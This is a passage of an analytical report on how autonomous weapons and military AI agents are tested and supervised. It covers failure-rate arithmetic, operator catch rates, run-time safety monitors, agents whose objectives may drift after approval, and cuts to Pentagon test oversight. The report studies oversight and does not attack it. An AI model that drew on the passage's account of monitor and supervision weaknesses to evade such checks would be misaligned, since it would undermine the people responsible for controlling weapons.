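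Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, found a related gap in the Pentagon's rules for buying software. They traced an imaginary AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning stage of its main software pathway. The pathway provided a workable basis for testing and frequent releases, but gave weak or no direction on when to retrain a model or how to manage a gradual decline in its performance. Supplementary guidance filled some of the gaps, but programme offices would still have to decide much of this themselves and could treat similar updates very differently.

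Some future weapons may also change without an update, because they keep learning after deployment. The guidebook notes that test results for such systems describe them only as they were when tested. Their performance can later drift from those results, or they can lose the ability to handle rare situations because they mostly encounter common ones.

### Testing the operator with the machine

Testing the machine alone cannot establish the residual error rate, which also depends on how many of the machine's errors people miss. The direct method is to run the whole team through thousands of trials. Testing the machine and its operators separately, then multiplying the results, appears to require far fewer. If the machine makes no errors in 299 trials, testers can show that it is wrong less than 1% of the time. If operators then catch all of 29 planted errors, their miss rate is probably below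 10%. Multiplying the two bounds gives an upper bound of one wrong attack in 1,000, after 328 trials.

The saving is smaller than it appears. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so testers can be only about 90% confident that both hold. Multiplying the bounds also assumes that the machine and its operators fail independently. If the coincident-failure ratio were 3, the combined bound would rise to three in 1,000.

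Operators are also unlikely to catch 29 out of 29 errors. If they catch 80 out of 100, their true miss rate could be as high as about 28%, and the machine would have to be wrong in fewer than 0.36% of its proposals to meet the same standard. Showing that takes about 840 trials of the machine without an error.

Testers also have to decide how often to plant errors. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, as might happen with a good machine, an operator must review 10,000 proposals to meet 100 errors, which takes 500 hours at three minutes each. If half are wrong, the operator needs only 200 proposals and ten hours. But people catch more errors when errors are common, so this shorter test would overstate how well operators catch rare ones. A better plan might divide the 500 hours among 25 operators and have each work several full shifts. Using more operators would also make the result depend less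 on one unusually careful or careless person.

The workload has to be realistic too. If a unit plans to give one person six drones, testers should measure the catch rate with six drones, radio delays, and several drones needing attention at once. They should also try smaller and larger numbers of drones to see where the catch rate starts to fall. Commanders could then use the results to limit how many drones each operator supervises.

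The planted faults should include wrong labels, frozen video, outdated maps, lost links and confusion about which mode the weapon is in. Mode confusion may have contributed to the second Patriot shootdown in 2003. The Department of Defense guidebook describes test equipment that can alter sensor readings and inject software faults. Testers can also fly a real drone against simulated targets, so an operator can approve a wrong attack without hurting anyone. They also need to record vetoes of correct attacks, since an operator who expects planted faults may start vetoing too many.

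### The Pentagon's guidebook

The guidebook, published in September 2025, recommends testing in repeated cycles. Testers first run large batches of simulated trials on one part of the system, such as the camera and the software that detects targets. These runs show where the software succeeds easily, where it always fails and where its performance changes sharply. Testers then run the more expensive live trials, mainly on the uncertain cases. If the live results disagree with the simulation, engineers correct the simulation and repeat the batch. Each new cycle adds more of the system or more of its intended uses, until testers are testing the complete weapon.

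The guidebook adds many other methods and recommends combining them because none provides enough evidence alone. Engineers can use mathematical proofs for some algorithms, and can install instruments that record what the software detected and why it chose an action. These instruments could help testers tell whether a wrong attack came from a bad sensor, a coding error or poor training data. The guidebook acknowledges that methods able to cover a huge number of situations rely on simplifications, while the most realistic tests are too slow and expensive to cover many.

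One of its examples shows how much an ordinary safety review can miss. An uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network had already been through its mandatory safety reviews. Before flight tests, experts analysed step by step how the people and software could issue unsafe commands to the aircraft. They found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some handovers between the human and the software were ambiguous, and a manoeuvre meant to make a handover safe might not have been. This kind of analysis costs far less than thousands of flights, but its quality depends on the experts and it does not produce a failure rate.

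The guidebook also describes performance growth curves, which plot failures over time to predict when a system will be good enough. Suppose a weapon fails in 10% of its first 100 trials, and fixing the faults cuts the failure rate by a quarter each time the total number of trials doubles. Reaching 1% would take about eight doublings, or roughly 25,600 trials, most of which would have to be simulated. Such curves are one of the few ways to estimate a date from evidence. But every fix changes the software, so the final version still needs its own confirming trials. Most of these models also ignore changes in the environment, so a curve fitted before the enemy introduces a new kind of jamming may be badly wrong afterwards.

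The guidebook is weakest on the human operator. Its executive summary says the Pentagon's models and measures for human-autonomy teams "are not yet comprehensive or mature". According to the guidebook, current measures rely on single-use test cases that do not account for people and machines working as partners, and programmes often have few resources for measuring human performance. It suggests supplementing questionnaires about how operators felt with measures such as accuracy, response time and how closely the result matches the commander's intent.

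Measuring only accuracy and speed could hide poor supervision. If 5% of a machine's proposals are wrong, an operator who approves everything is 95% accurate and very fast. To reveal the problem, a test report would need to give separate figures for how often operators veto wrong proposals and how often they veto correct ones.

For weapons with a person on the loop, the guidebook recommends testing whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the operator, and whether the operator responds well. Tests built around alerts are useful for faults the system detects, but they would not measure how often operators catch the more worrying errors that it misses, such as labeling a bus as a tank with high confidence.

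The guidebook also excludes decision aids that do not physically act, such as software that only proposes targets. That is reasonable for a manual about autonomous machines, and a companion guidebook covers AI more generally.

### AI agents in command and control

Testers can use even immature measures only if they can say what they are testing. That is harder with AI agents, which are general-purpose models given memory, software tools and the ability to take many steps towards a goal. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a system of agents meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

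*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which hold less well for AI agents.

| What ordinary testing assumes | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can define the range of possible behaviour | The agent chooses its own steps towards a goal |
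| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent decides which sources to consult |
| The system's connections are fixed | The agent may pick new tools or add other agents after approval |
| Behaviour is repeatable | Each output becomes the next input, so variations can build up |
| Evidence stays current | The agent's memory changes even without an update |
| Objectives stay stable | Objectives may shift under operational pressure |
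| Results for the parts apply to the whole | Agents that work well separately can conflict when combined |
| A person can supervise the system | Agents are opaque, keep changing and delegate work, leaving less time to intervene |

Testers should examine an agent's whole sequence of steps, because small chances of error add up. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and each has a 1% chance of error. If the errors are independent and the agent never corrects them, about 18% of runs will contain at least one error, even though scoring each step separately would show 99% accuracy.

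Richard and colleagues analyse the problem as an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. Testers may have a sensible claim and plenty of sound results, but lack a good reason to think the agent in use will behave like the one they tested. More tests of the same kind would not supply that reason.

They propose narrower claims. A force could approve an agent for a defined set of missions, judge its full sequence of steps as well as its final answer, and have software enforce rules while the agent runs. It could also repeat the same task many times and report how much the results vary. After fielding, it would monitor the agent for changes in behaviour or goals, remeasure its performance at intervals and expand its use in stages. Someone would be responsible for the remaining risk, and the evidence would no longer count under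 conditions set in advance.

An expiry rule seems particularly useful, since it would stop commanders from relying on two-year-old test results for a system that has since changed. The paper relies on a document review and expert interviews, so it does not show how often these assumptions fail in real agents. Its remedies also depend on some methods that are not yet mature. It covers agents for planning and command and excludes simpler image-recognition models like those in many drones, though some of the same assumptions clearly fail for them too.

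The researchers identify supervision as a problem but leave its assessment for later work, for two reasons. Assessing it requires experiments on people, which fall outside the testing practices they reviewed, and operators cannot learn how far to trust a system until its performance is stable. The second reason suggests stabilizing an agent's performance before measuring how well people supervise it. A force that keeps changing the agent will struggle to measure supervision, and any figure it obtains may soon be out of date.

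### Ways to need fewer live trials

Defenders of faster fielding have good replies to the demand for thousands of live trials: simulation, run-time limits on the weapon's behaviour, approval for a narrow operating envelope and monitoring in use. The savings below are hypothetical, but they show what each method would have to achieve.

**Simulation** can cover far more situations than live tests. The Department of Defense guidebook mentions examining trillions of simulated scenarios, but describes simulation as a complement to live testing and not a replacement. A little arithmetic explains why. A live failure must occur either in a scenario where the simulation also fails or in one where the simulation and reality disagree, so:

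live failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of disagreement

A weapon's failure rate in live use is at most its failure rate in simulation plus the rate at which live and simulated results disagree. Millions of simulated runs can show that the first rate is tiny, but testers can measure the second only by running the same scenarios live. If 299 live runs all match their simulations, the disagreement rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 matching pairs. Live testing alone would need the same number of failure-free runs to show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, so simulation saves no live trials without further assumptions.

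Simulation can save many live trials if testers trust it to find the difficult situations. Suppose it shows that failures are confined to the hardest 10% of scenarios. A failure rate below 1% in those scenarios then means an overall rate below one in 1,000, so 299 live trials there can replace 2,995 across all scenarios. This works only if the simulation is right about the easy 90%, where the most surprising failures may occur. A cautious team would run some live trials there as well.

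**Run-time limits** use a simpler program to monitor the main software and block unsafe actions, such as firing outside a set area. Under the guidebook, testers can provide weaker evidence about the main software if they have validated this monitor. Suppose the monitor stops at least 90% of wrong attacks. The main software then only needs a failure rate below 1%, which takes 299 trials without a failure to show. Testing the monitor takes another 29 trials with planted faults, provided it stops them all. This is the same calculation as for an operator, and it has the same weakness, because the monitor and the main software may fail for the same reason.

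A monitor can be very good at enforcing geographical and time limits, because engineers can write those rules exactly and sometimes prove that the software follows them. But it needs accurate data on the weapon's position, so jamming or false navigation signals could defeat it. A rule about location also does not distinguish a truck full of soldiers from one full of civilians. Limits enforced while the weapon is operating could therefore greatly reduce the testing needed for weapons at sea with a well-defined engagement area, but reduce it much less for drones that search for vehicles among civilians.

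**A narrow operating envelope** means testers have fewer conditions to cover. Suppose a force wants to use a drone in five kinds of terrain and requires a failure rate below one in 1,000 in each. It would need 2,995 trials without a failure in each terrain, or 14,975 in all. Approving the drone for one terrain would take only 2,995 trials, and they would be more likely to resemble real use. The guidebook similarly suggests certifying autonomous systems task by task, much as people earn qualifications in stages.

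This approach works only if units respect the limits. The GBU-12 is a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, but the guidebook describes how aircrews developed ways to use it against moving vehicles. The adaptation was valuable, and the aircrews could judge what they were doing. Soldiers under pressure will be tempted to adapt an autonomous drone in the same way, but its software may handle the new task badly without any sign of trouble. A software lock could enforce some limits, although commanders would probably want a way to override it in an emergency.

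**Monitoring in use** lets a force field a weapon after fewer trials and collect the remaining evidence afterwards. The force could begin with 299 clean trials, which give a bound of 1%, and then count real attacks towards the other 2,696. It still needs the same amount of evidence in total, but it collects most of it on the battlefield, and an attack counts only if someone finds out whether it was right.

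The number of wrong attacks a weapon makes before investigators find one depends largely on the share of attacks they examine. If they examine 30% at random and always recognise a mistake, the weapon will make about three wrong attacks on average. If they examine 3%, it will make about 33. The weapon's error rate does not change this average, only how long the mistakes take to happen. A force that investigates few of its own strikes is therefore poorly suited to learning through use, however quickly it can update its software.

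The methods work best together. A ship-defence gun with a small envelope, strict run-time limits and a well-understood simulation might need only a few hundred live trials to support a strong claim. A drone that searches for vehicles near villages benefits less from each method, because its envelope is hard to define, simple rules cannot catch wrong identifications and investigators often cannot reach the target afterwards.

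### Who checks the tests

The American military services run most of their own tests. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, independently checks whether those tests are adequate and what they show. Under Directive 3000.09, it also helps decide what retesting an autonomous weapon needs after its software changes.

Hegseth's memo of 27 May 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cut the office to 30 civilian positions and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support within seven days. Hegseth wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that did not help the Pentagon deploy weapons quickly. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

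The office had 126 civilian positions before the order, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress, shows a partial recovery since then. Its appendix lists 30 authorised positions in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The appendix's figures for May 2025 add up to only 89, and it is unclear why they differ from Breaking Defense's 126.

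The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some programmes had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. Even so, the number of programmes per authorised civilian position rose from about two to almost four. Staff told GAO they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings.

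Two of the losses seem especially relevant to near-autonomous weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staff pointed to gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, including the jamming that many of these weapons must survive. The office also lost its emerging technologies directorate. It protected some work, and its new cyber and space units recovered faster than most others.

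Many new weapons may also go without the office's oversight. In February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and early fielding. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational testing that the law requires. GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a problem the office would have caught. Such a case would be hard to identify, because without the office's oversight there might be no record of the problem.

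More staff would not be enough if testers became involved too late. In a December 2025 review, GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with those of leading companies and made 13 recommendations. It wanted testers to help plan programmes from the start, test repeatedly as designs change, and get continuing feedback from users. It also recommended more use of digital twins, detailed computer models that engineers keep matched to a particular weapon. MeriTalk reports that the policies for urgent purchases and software already reflected some of these practices, but those for major weapons and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not.

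The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which would have required the Navy's test plans to set out how programmes would get continuing input from users. The Navy replied that its policy was already for programmes to work with fleet operators, but GAO stood by its recommendation. The operators of a supervised weapon are part of the system being tested. If they first use the weapon in the final trials, developers may not discover until then that people cannot catch its mistakes. At that stage, it is most expensive to change the screen, the crew size or the number of weapons each person supervises.

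## What combat use and trials have shown

Automatic guns have protected warships for more than 40 years with few known accidents. In Ukraine, drones that steer themselves over the last stretch seem to hit far more often than drones that a pilot steers all the way. Neither record shows how often the weapons selected the wrong target or how often a person stopped them. The evidence is also weaker for weapons with broader tasks. It is strongest for guns that fire at incoming missiles and weakest for drones that search for their own targets.

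### Guns that defend ships and bases

The US Navy put a prototype Phalanx on a warship in 1973. It later fired several kinds of missile at a retired destroyer carrying another prototype, and the gun shot them all down, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. Combat has added less evidence than might be expected from four decades of service, because the gun is a last resort. The destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to stop a Houthi missile in January 2024, and was the first American ship to need the gun in that campaign, according to TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. Most of the record therefore consists of time when the gun could have fired at something harmless and did not. This counts in its favour, but navies do not seem to publish how many hours their guns have spent in automatic mode.

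These guns are easier to supervise than most autonomous weapons. Few harmless objects fly fast and low straight at a warship, the sea around it usually holds few civilians, and the gun is effective only to a mile or so. The crew has to decide whether anything friendly will come within range while automatic mode is on, which they can often check beforehand, but they don't have to judge each shot. The land version, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, has an equally narrow task, but more people are usually nearby, so its shells explode in the air if they miss.

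In the two best-known Phalanx accidents, friendly forces were within range of the gun. In one of them, in February 1991, the gun on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode and locked on to chaff (a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar) released by the battleship Missouri. *The C-RAM in action*, a post on an aviation forum, reports that four rounds hit the Missouri, two to three miles away, and injured nobody.

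In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri accidentally shot down an American A-6 attack plane while practising against a small target the plane was towing. The ship's gun was firing 50 rounds a second under clear skies, and both crew members had time to eject, according to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. The plane was flying at 340 knots with the target 5.5 to 6 km behind it, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, which relies on unofficial sources. At that speed the target was only about half a minute behind. A forum post adds that an inquiry blamed the gunnery officer for ordering fire before the plane had left the area the gun could reach. If so, the mistake was made by the supervisor, and the gun worked as designed.

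In March 2018, Israel's Iron Dome, which fires missiles at incoming rockets, launched about 20 interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza. The Israeli military blamed over-sensitive settings. The interceptors were expensive, but the mistake does not seem to have hurt anyone.

People also misidentify aircraft when they make the decision themselves. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The second jet's pilot said in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the missile passed one to two plane lengths behind the jet. Janes reports that the Navy found many causes for this and three other accidents on the same deployment. The case shows that a crew's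 approval is a weak safeguard when the crew misunderstands the situation, though it doesn't show that an automatic mode would have done better.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017), Brian Hall, then an analyst with the US Joint Staff, wrote that the record of such systems showed the need for safeguards against civilian casualties, firing too early, friendly fire and unintended escalation. Nobody outside the navies knows the number of engagements or near misses, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate. The record does support trusting people to supervise these guns in open water, but much less so in crowded airspace, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed.

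### What terminal guidance does

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews, describes how a pilot uses VGI-9, one of the most common guidance systems. The pilot enters a code to unlock it, then flies the drone towards the target area while watching live video. If jamming breaks the connection, a cruise-control mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. The pilot then finds a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. The software steers from then on, though the pilot can still make small corrections to the drone's course if the connection holds.

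A rival module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. One algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network updates the target's outline as the target moves.

A drone that has locked on to its target no longer needs the link to its operator. This helps against moving vehicles, which are very hard to hit by hand because video and commands can lag by two or three seconds. It also helps against the small jammers that Russian units use to protect valuable equipment, because the drone can lock on from outside their radius of 200 to 300 metres.

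According to CSIS, the range at which drones can recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and 1 km in 36 seconds. The longer range therefore leaves more time after lock-on for a soldier to surrender or a civilian car to pull alongside. If the link fails at lock-on, nobody can call off the attack during that time.

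Longer range can also make the pilot's decision less independent. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, an October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, praised software that spots a target from a kilometre away and draws a square round it, even when the operator can't see the target. This helps find camouflaged vehicles, but an operator who approves a square without seeing what is in it isn't checking the machine's identification.

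The label on the square may not help much either. ZIR, another Ukrainian system, recognises civilian cars and minivans as target types, along with tanks, artillery and infantry. This makes military sense because both armies use civilian vehicles, but a pilot who sees the label "minivan" still has to work out who is inside.

One strike with a drone called the Bumblebee shows that it can finish an attack after losing its link, but also that a hit may reveal little about the damage done. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes the target as a suspected Russian drone crew in some abandoned warehouses. Jamming had already brought down two ordinary drones sent against the crew. A navigator compared the Bumblebee's video with a digital map to confirm the building, and the pilot then handed control to the drone. It lost its link near the ground, kept going and exploded against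 an outer wall. Nobody knew whether it had hurt any Russian soldiers. The manufacturer's documents list more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, but the article does not say how many ended like this one.

### Claimed hit rates

CSIS's interviewees, who came from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, agreed that guidance raises the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. In The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhniuk, who runs The Fourth Law, claims a rise from 20% to 80%, based on preliminary results from one brigade that uses his products. Neither source gives the number of flights. Most of the people who supplied the figures make these drones or fight with them, and no independent tester appears to have checked the results.

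The size of the gain depends on which pilots are used for comparison. Front-line operators told CSIS that small-drone missions usually succeed 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. A rate of 70–80% is 1.4 to 2.7 times as high as theirs. The guided drones may also have gone to better units or flown against easier targets. A hit here means landing within what operators call a "reasonable" radius, so a tank that is hit may be damaged but still usable.

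A large gain is still plausible, because guidance removes the known causes of many misses. CSIS also reports that units now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which fits the claimed rates. Some extrapolations from these figures are harder to believe. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that Ukraine wanted half the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, up from 0.5%, and suggested that this would easily multiply killing power twelvefold. If half the drones in a fleet of constant size become three or four times as likely to hit, total hits rise by a factor of only 2 to 2.5.

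The main problem with using a hit rate to judge supervision is that it reflects missed targets but not wrongly chosen ones. Suppose pilots lock on to 100 vehicles, and eight are not legitimate targets, such as a farm tractor that looks like a gun carrier. If the drones hit 15% of the time, they destroy about one of those eight. If the hit rate rises to 75%, they destroy six, but the share of hits that are on wrong vehicles stays at 8%.

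In the example, drones with guidance also destroy five times as many legitimate targets, and the number that miss and explode somewhere else falls from 85 to 25, so this is not an argument against guidance. But a brigade could report an excellent hit rate without knowing whether its pilots choose targets well.

### Drones that choose their own targets

The earliest public claim of this kind comes from Libya. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces there had used weapons that could attack without a link to an operator, including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while choosing its own target, and the manufacturer said that an operator must approve the drone's attacks. The case shows how hard it is for outside observers to tell whether a drone was operating autonomously.

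Most of what is known about a Ukrainian test in 2024 comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who supplied the technology and so has an interest in how it is seen. He told New Scientist that a unit had sent ten quadcopters 3 to 5 km towards the front. After about ten minutes they switched to a "Terminator mode", in which AI searched for targets and attacked them. There was no video link. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, in a passage reproduced in Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026).

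Nobody could watch the test, so the unit later sent piloted drones to look at the area. The piloted drones found several dead soldiers and a truck, and the unit concluded that the ten drones were responsible, according to TSN's *Как украинские дроны с ШИ впервые в истории сами решили убить оккупантов*. Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, and Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer questions about it. Even if all ten drones had attacked legitimate targets, which nobody claims to know, ten trials without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 26%. The unit also apparently expected to find only Russian troops on that battlefield, so the test provides very little evidence about places where civilians live.

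Russia's V2U drone has gone further into regular use. The weapons technology expert Amy McAuliffe writes in *Lethal algorithms* that Russia fielded it in early 2025, and that versions from late that year had no hardware for communicating with an operator. By design, no one can supervise those versions after launch. Most of what outsiders know about the V2U comes from Ukrainian analysis of wrecks, which can show what a drone was able to do but usually not why it dived at a particular object.

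The best-documented civilian deaths happened in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station. Ukrainian investigators think AI chose its final target. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, gives their reasons. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Molniyas that struck the city had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas. This drone's computer was not encrypted, so experts could read terrain images that kept it on course and code that, they said, showed which objects it was trained to attack. They believe a person programmed it to fly to the petrol station, where it would look for something like a propane tank.

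The evidence is good but incomplete. It comes from one side in the war, and the newspaper's article did not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people, though reporters photographed the computers in two other drones. Experts disagree about how to describe the drone. McAuliffe calls its autonomy partial because people picked the general target area. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called it a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects, according to Interia's *Pierwszy taki atak w Ukrainie?*. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS considers the attack the first documented case of a drone with autonomous target selection killing civilians.

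The software may not have picked a wrong target. Interia reports that the drone was trying to fly over the station when it hit a wall and exploded. A person had already put civilians in danger by deciding to attack a petrol station in a city. A pilot with a working link might have avoided the wall, but might then have hit the propane tanks and killed more people. This attack would probably count only as a miss in a table of hit rates.

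Ukraine's position is less clear than its official rule suggests. TSN reports that, according to representatives of Ukrainian arms companies, the government forbids the use of AI in the final stage of an attack but is discussing whether to relax the rule. Yet Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. As of August, Meduza had found no reports of deaths from those tests. The ban may have an exception for experiments, or officials may distinguish between choosing a target and attacking it in a way they haven't explained.

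The same question arises for the Hornet, an American-designed drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply convoys. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, said that Ukraine can send hundreds towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them to military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, says that drones of this class home in "semi-autonomously". It is unclear from either account whether a person usually approves each strike, which determines whether the Hornet counts as an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

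Long flights add another risk. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said that a drone flying 200 km by itself could develop an error on the way and end up threatening civilians or its own side. Even if a person had chosen a safe search area, the drone would then be searching a different one.

Many operations that sound autonomous are remotely controlled. Ukraine announced in April 2026 that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* points out that people had steered the robots by remote control in a similar operation in 2024. Counting remotely controlled missions would make the record of autonomous weapons look much longer than it is.

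### How recognition holds up when conditions change

A drone that chooses its own targets is limited by how well it can recognise them. Bondar told The Kyiv Independent that the software in Ukrainian drones can tell a tank from a person, but that nobody had worked out how to make it tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. She partly blames the training data, most of which comes from cheap analogue cameras. Better cameras would help in telling Russian soldiers from Ukrainian ones if their uniforms differ, but would help less in telling soldiers from civilians, who can look the same from above.

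Weather can interfere with simpler tasks. In one Ukrainian trial, an expensive reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car, and a cheap attack drone used the pictures to find it. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually corrected itself and reached the car. The navigation succeeded, but 20 minutes off course over a town would be alarming, particularly if the operators could not intervene.

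The CSIS paper gives two different accounts of how well AI handles decoys. Its summary says that AI helps counter camouflage and decoys that can fool the human eye, but a later chapter says that inflatable tanks and false guns confuse recognition software as well as people. Both could be true at different times, since engineers keep retraining the models on new decoys. An advantage measured one month could vanish the next if the enemy buys different decoys.

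A false-alarm rate can also mislead. The Decoder relays a rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones, but doesn't say whether this is the share of alarms that are false or the share of harmless sounds that trigger an alarm. In the second case, a network that heard 100 drones and 10,000 motorcycles would raise up to 100 correct alarms and 160 false ones. That would be tolerable for a system that only warns people but disastrous for a weapon that attacked whatever it detected.

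In 2021 a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental program that had learned to find a single missile in images taken at an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence scores implied about 90%. An operator who checked only the low-confidence results to save time would have missed most of the errors.

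Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while the Maven system was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These results are old for AI, and newer models may do much better. The size of the drop in snow matters more than the exact figures, because an operator who had learned to trust the system in summer would need to stop trusting it in winter.

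An enemy can also find weaknesses by trial and error. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre recounts how eight US Marines tried to reach a camera system trained for days to detect people. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree, and the system detected none of the eight. The two under the box were giggling, which a human guard would have noticed. Retraining would probably enable the system to detect these tricks too, but only after someone had used them.

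### Trials of aircraft and boats

The best-known test of AI in the air used the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. Between December 2022 and September 2023, DARPA and the Air Force flew it 21 times under AI control. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

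That is impressive flying, and keeping to safety rules at such speeds is harder than it sounds. But the statistical evidence is thin. Even 21 dogfights without a takeover would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 13%, and DARPA did not say how many dogfights there were. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the early flights provide little evidence about the final version.

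The dogfights do not show how well a pilot could supervise an armed wingman. The AI did not have to decide whether the other aircraft was an enemy, nobody fired a real weapon, and the safety pilots were sitting in the aircraft and could feel what it was doing. A pilot supervising a drone from another cockpit would have to rely on a screen and a radio link while also fighting.

In May and June 2025, the Swedish company Saab flew a Gripen E fighter three times with AI from the German company Helsing. The AI manoeuvred in simulated long-range combat and told the pilot when to fire, but the pilot decided whether to do so. Chinese researchers reported in 2023 that an AI-controlled drone had taken about 90 seconds to beat a drone flown by a human on the ground. Both trials were short demonstrations described by the people who ran them. The announced results covered flying and tactics, but not how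 often the AI misidentified aircraft or how often the pilot caught it doing so.

American drone boats have shown more basic problems. In July 2025, during a test off California, one boat stalled, and another hit its side and went over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters reported both accidents that August and attributed them to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the outside autonomy software.

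DroneXL, relaying a Wall Street Journal report from that September, reports further problems in Replicator, the Pentagon's programme to buy large numbers of cheap drones. A boat went adrift when its steering failed, and target-recognition software on uncrewed boats failed during drills. The account does not give the number of drills or specify whether the software missed real targets or identified false ones. Identifying false targets would be much worse on an armed boat near merchant ships.

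None of these boats is known to have attacked anything by mistake. The collisions still matter for supervision, because a person on the loop can prevent a wrong attack only if the machine stops when ordered to. Testers who measured how quickly operators noticed a problem, but assumed that the stop button always worked, would overestimate the whole system's reliability.

### Which mistakes would come to light

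Published accident reports give a fair idea of a weapon's safety only if people outside the programme would learn of most accidents. The share they would learn of varies greatly from one kind of evidence to another.

| Evidence | Number of uses made public | How outsiders would learn of a wrong attack or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ship-defence guns | A few trials and combat firings, no total | An allied crew or ship would probably report being hit, but near misses could stay secret |
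| Drones with terminal guidance | Percentages from makers and soldiers, and one maker's count of over 1,000 flights | A second drone often films the strike, but its unit decides what to release |
| Drones that choose targets | One test with ten drones, and uncounted attacks by both sides | The enemy may examine the wreck, or survivors may talk |
| AI-flown fighters | 21 flights of the X-62A and three of the Gripen E | The programme would have to announce it, unless an aircraft crashed |
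| US drone boats | Several accidents and faults, no total | Someone would have to tell a journalist, as happened in 2025 |

The evidence from Ukraine is lopsided because Ukrainian investigators have strong reasons to examine a Russian drone that killed civilians and publish what they find, but less reason to publicise a Ukrainian drone strike on the wrong truck in Crimea. Russian claims about such a strike would be hard to trust. The absence of reported civilian deaths from Ukraine's tests is therefore only weak evidence that the drones select the right targets.

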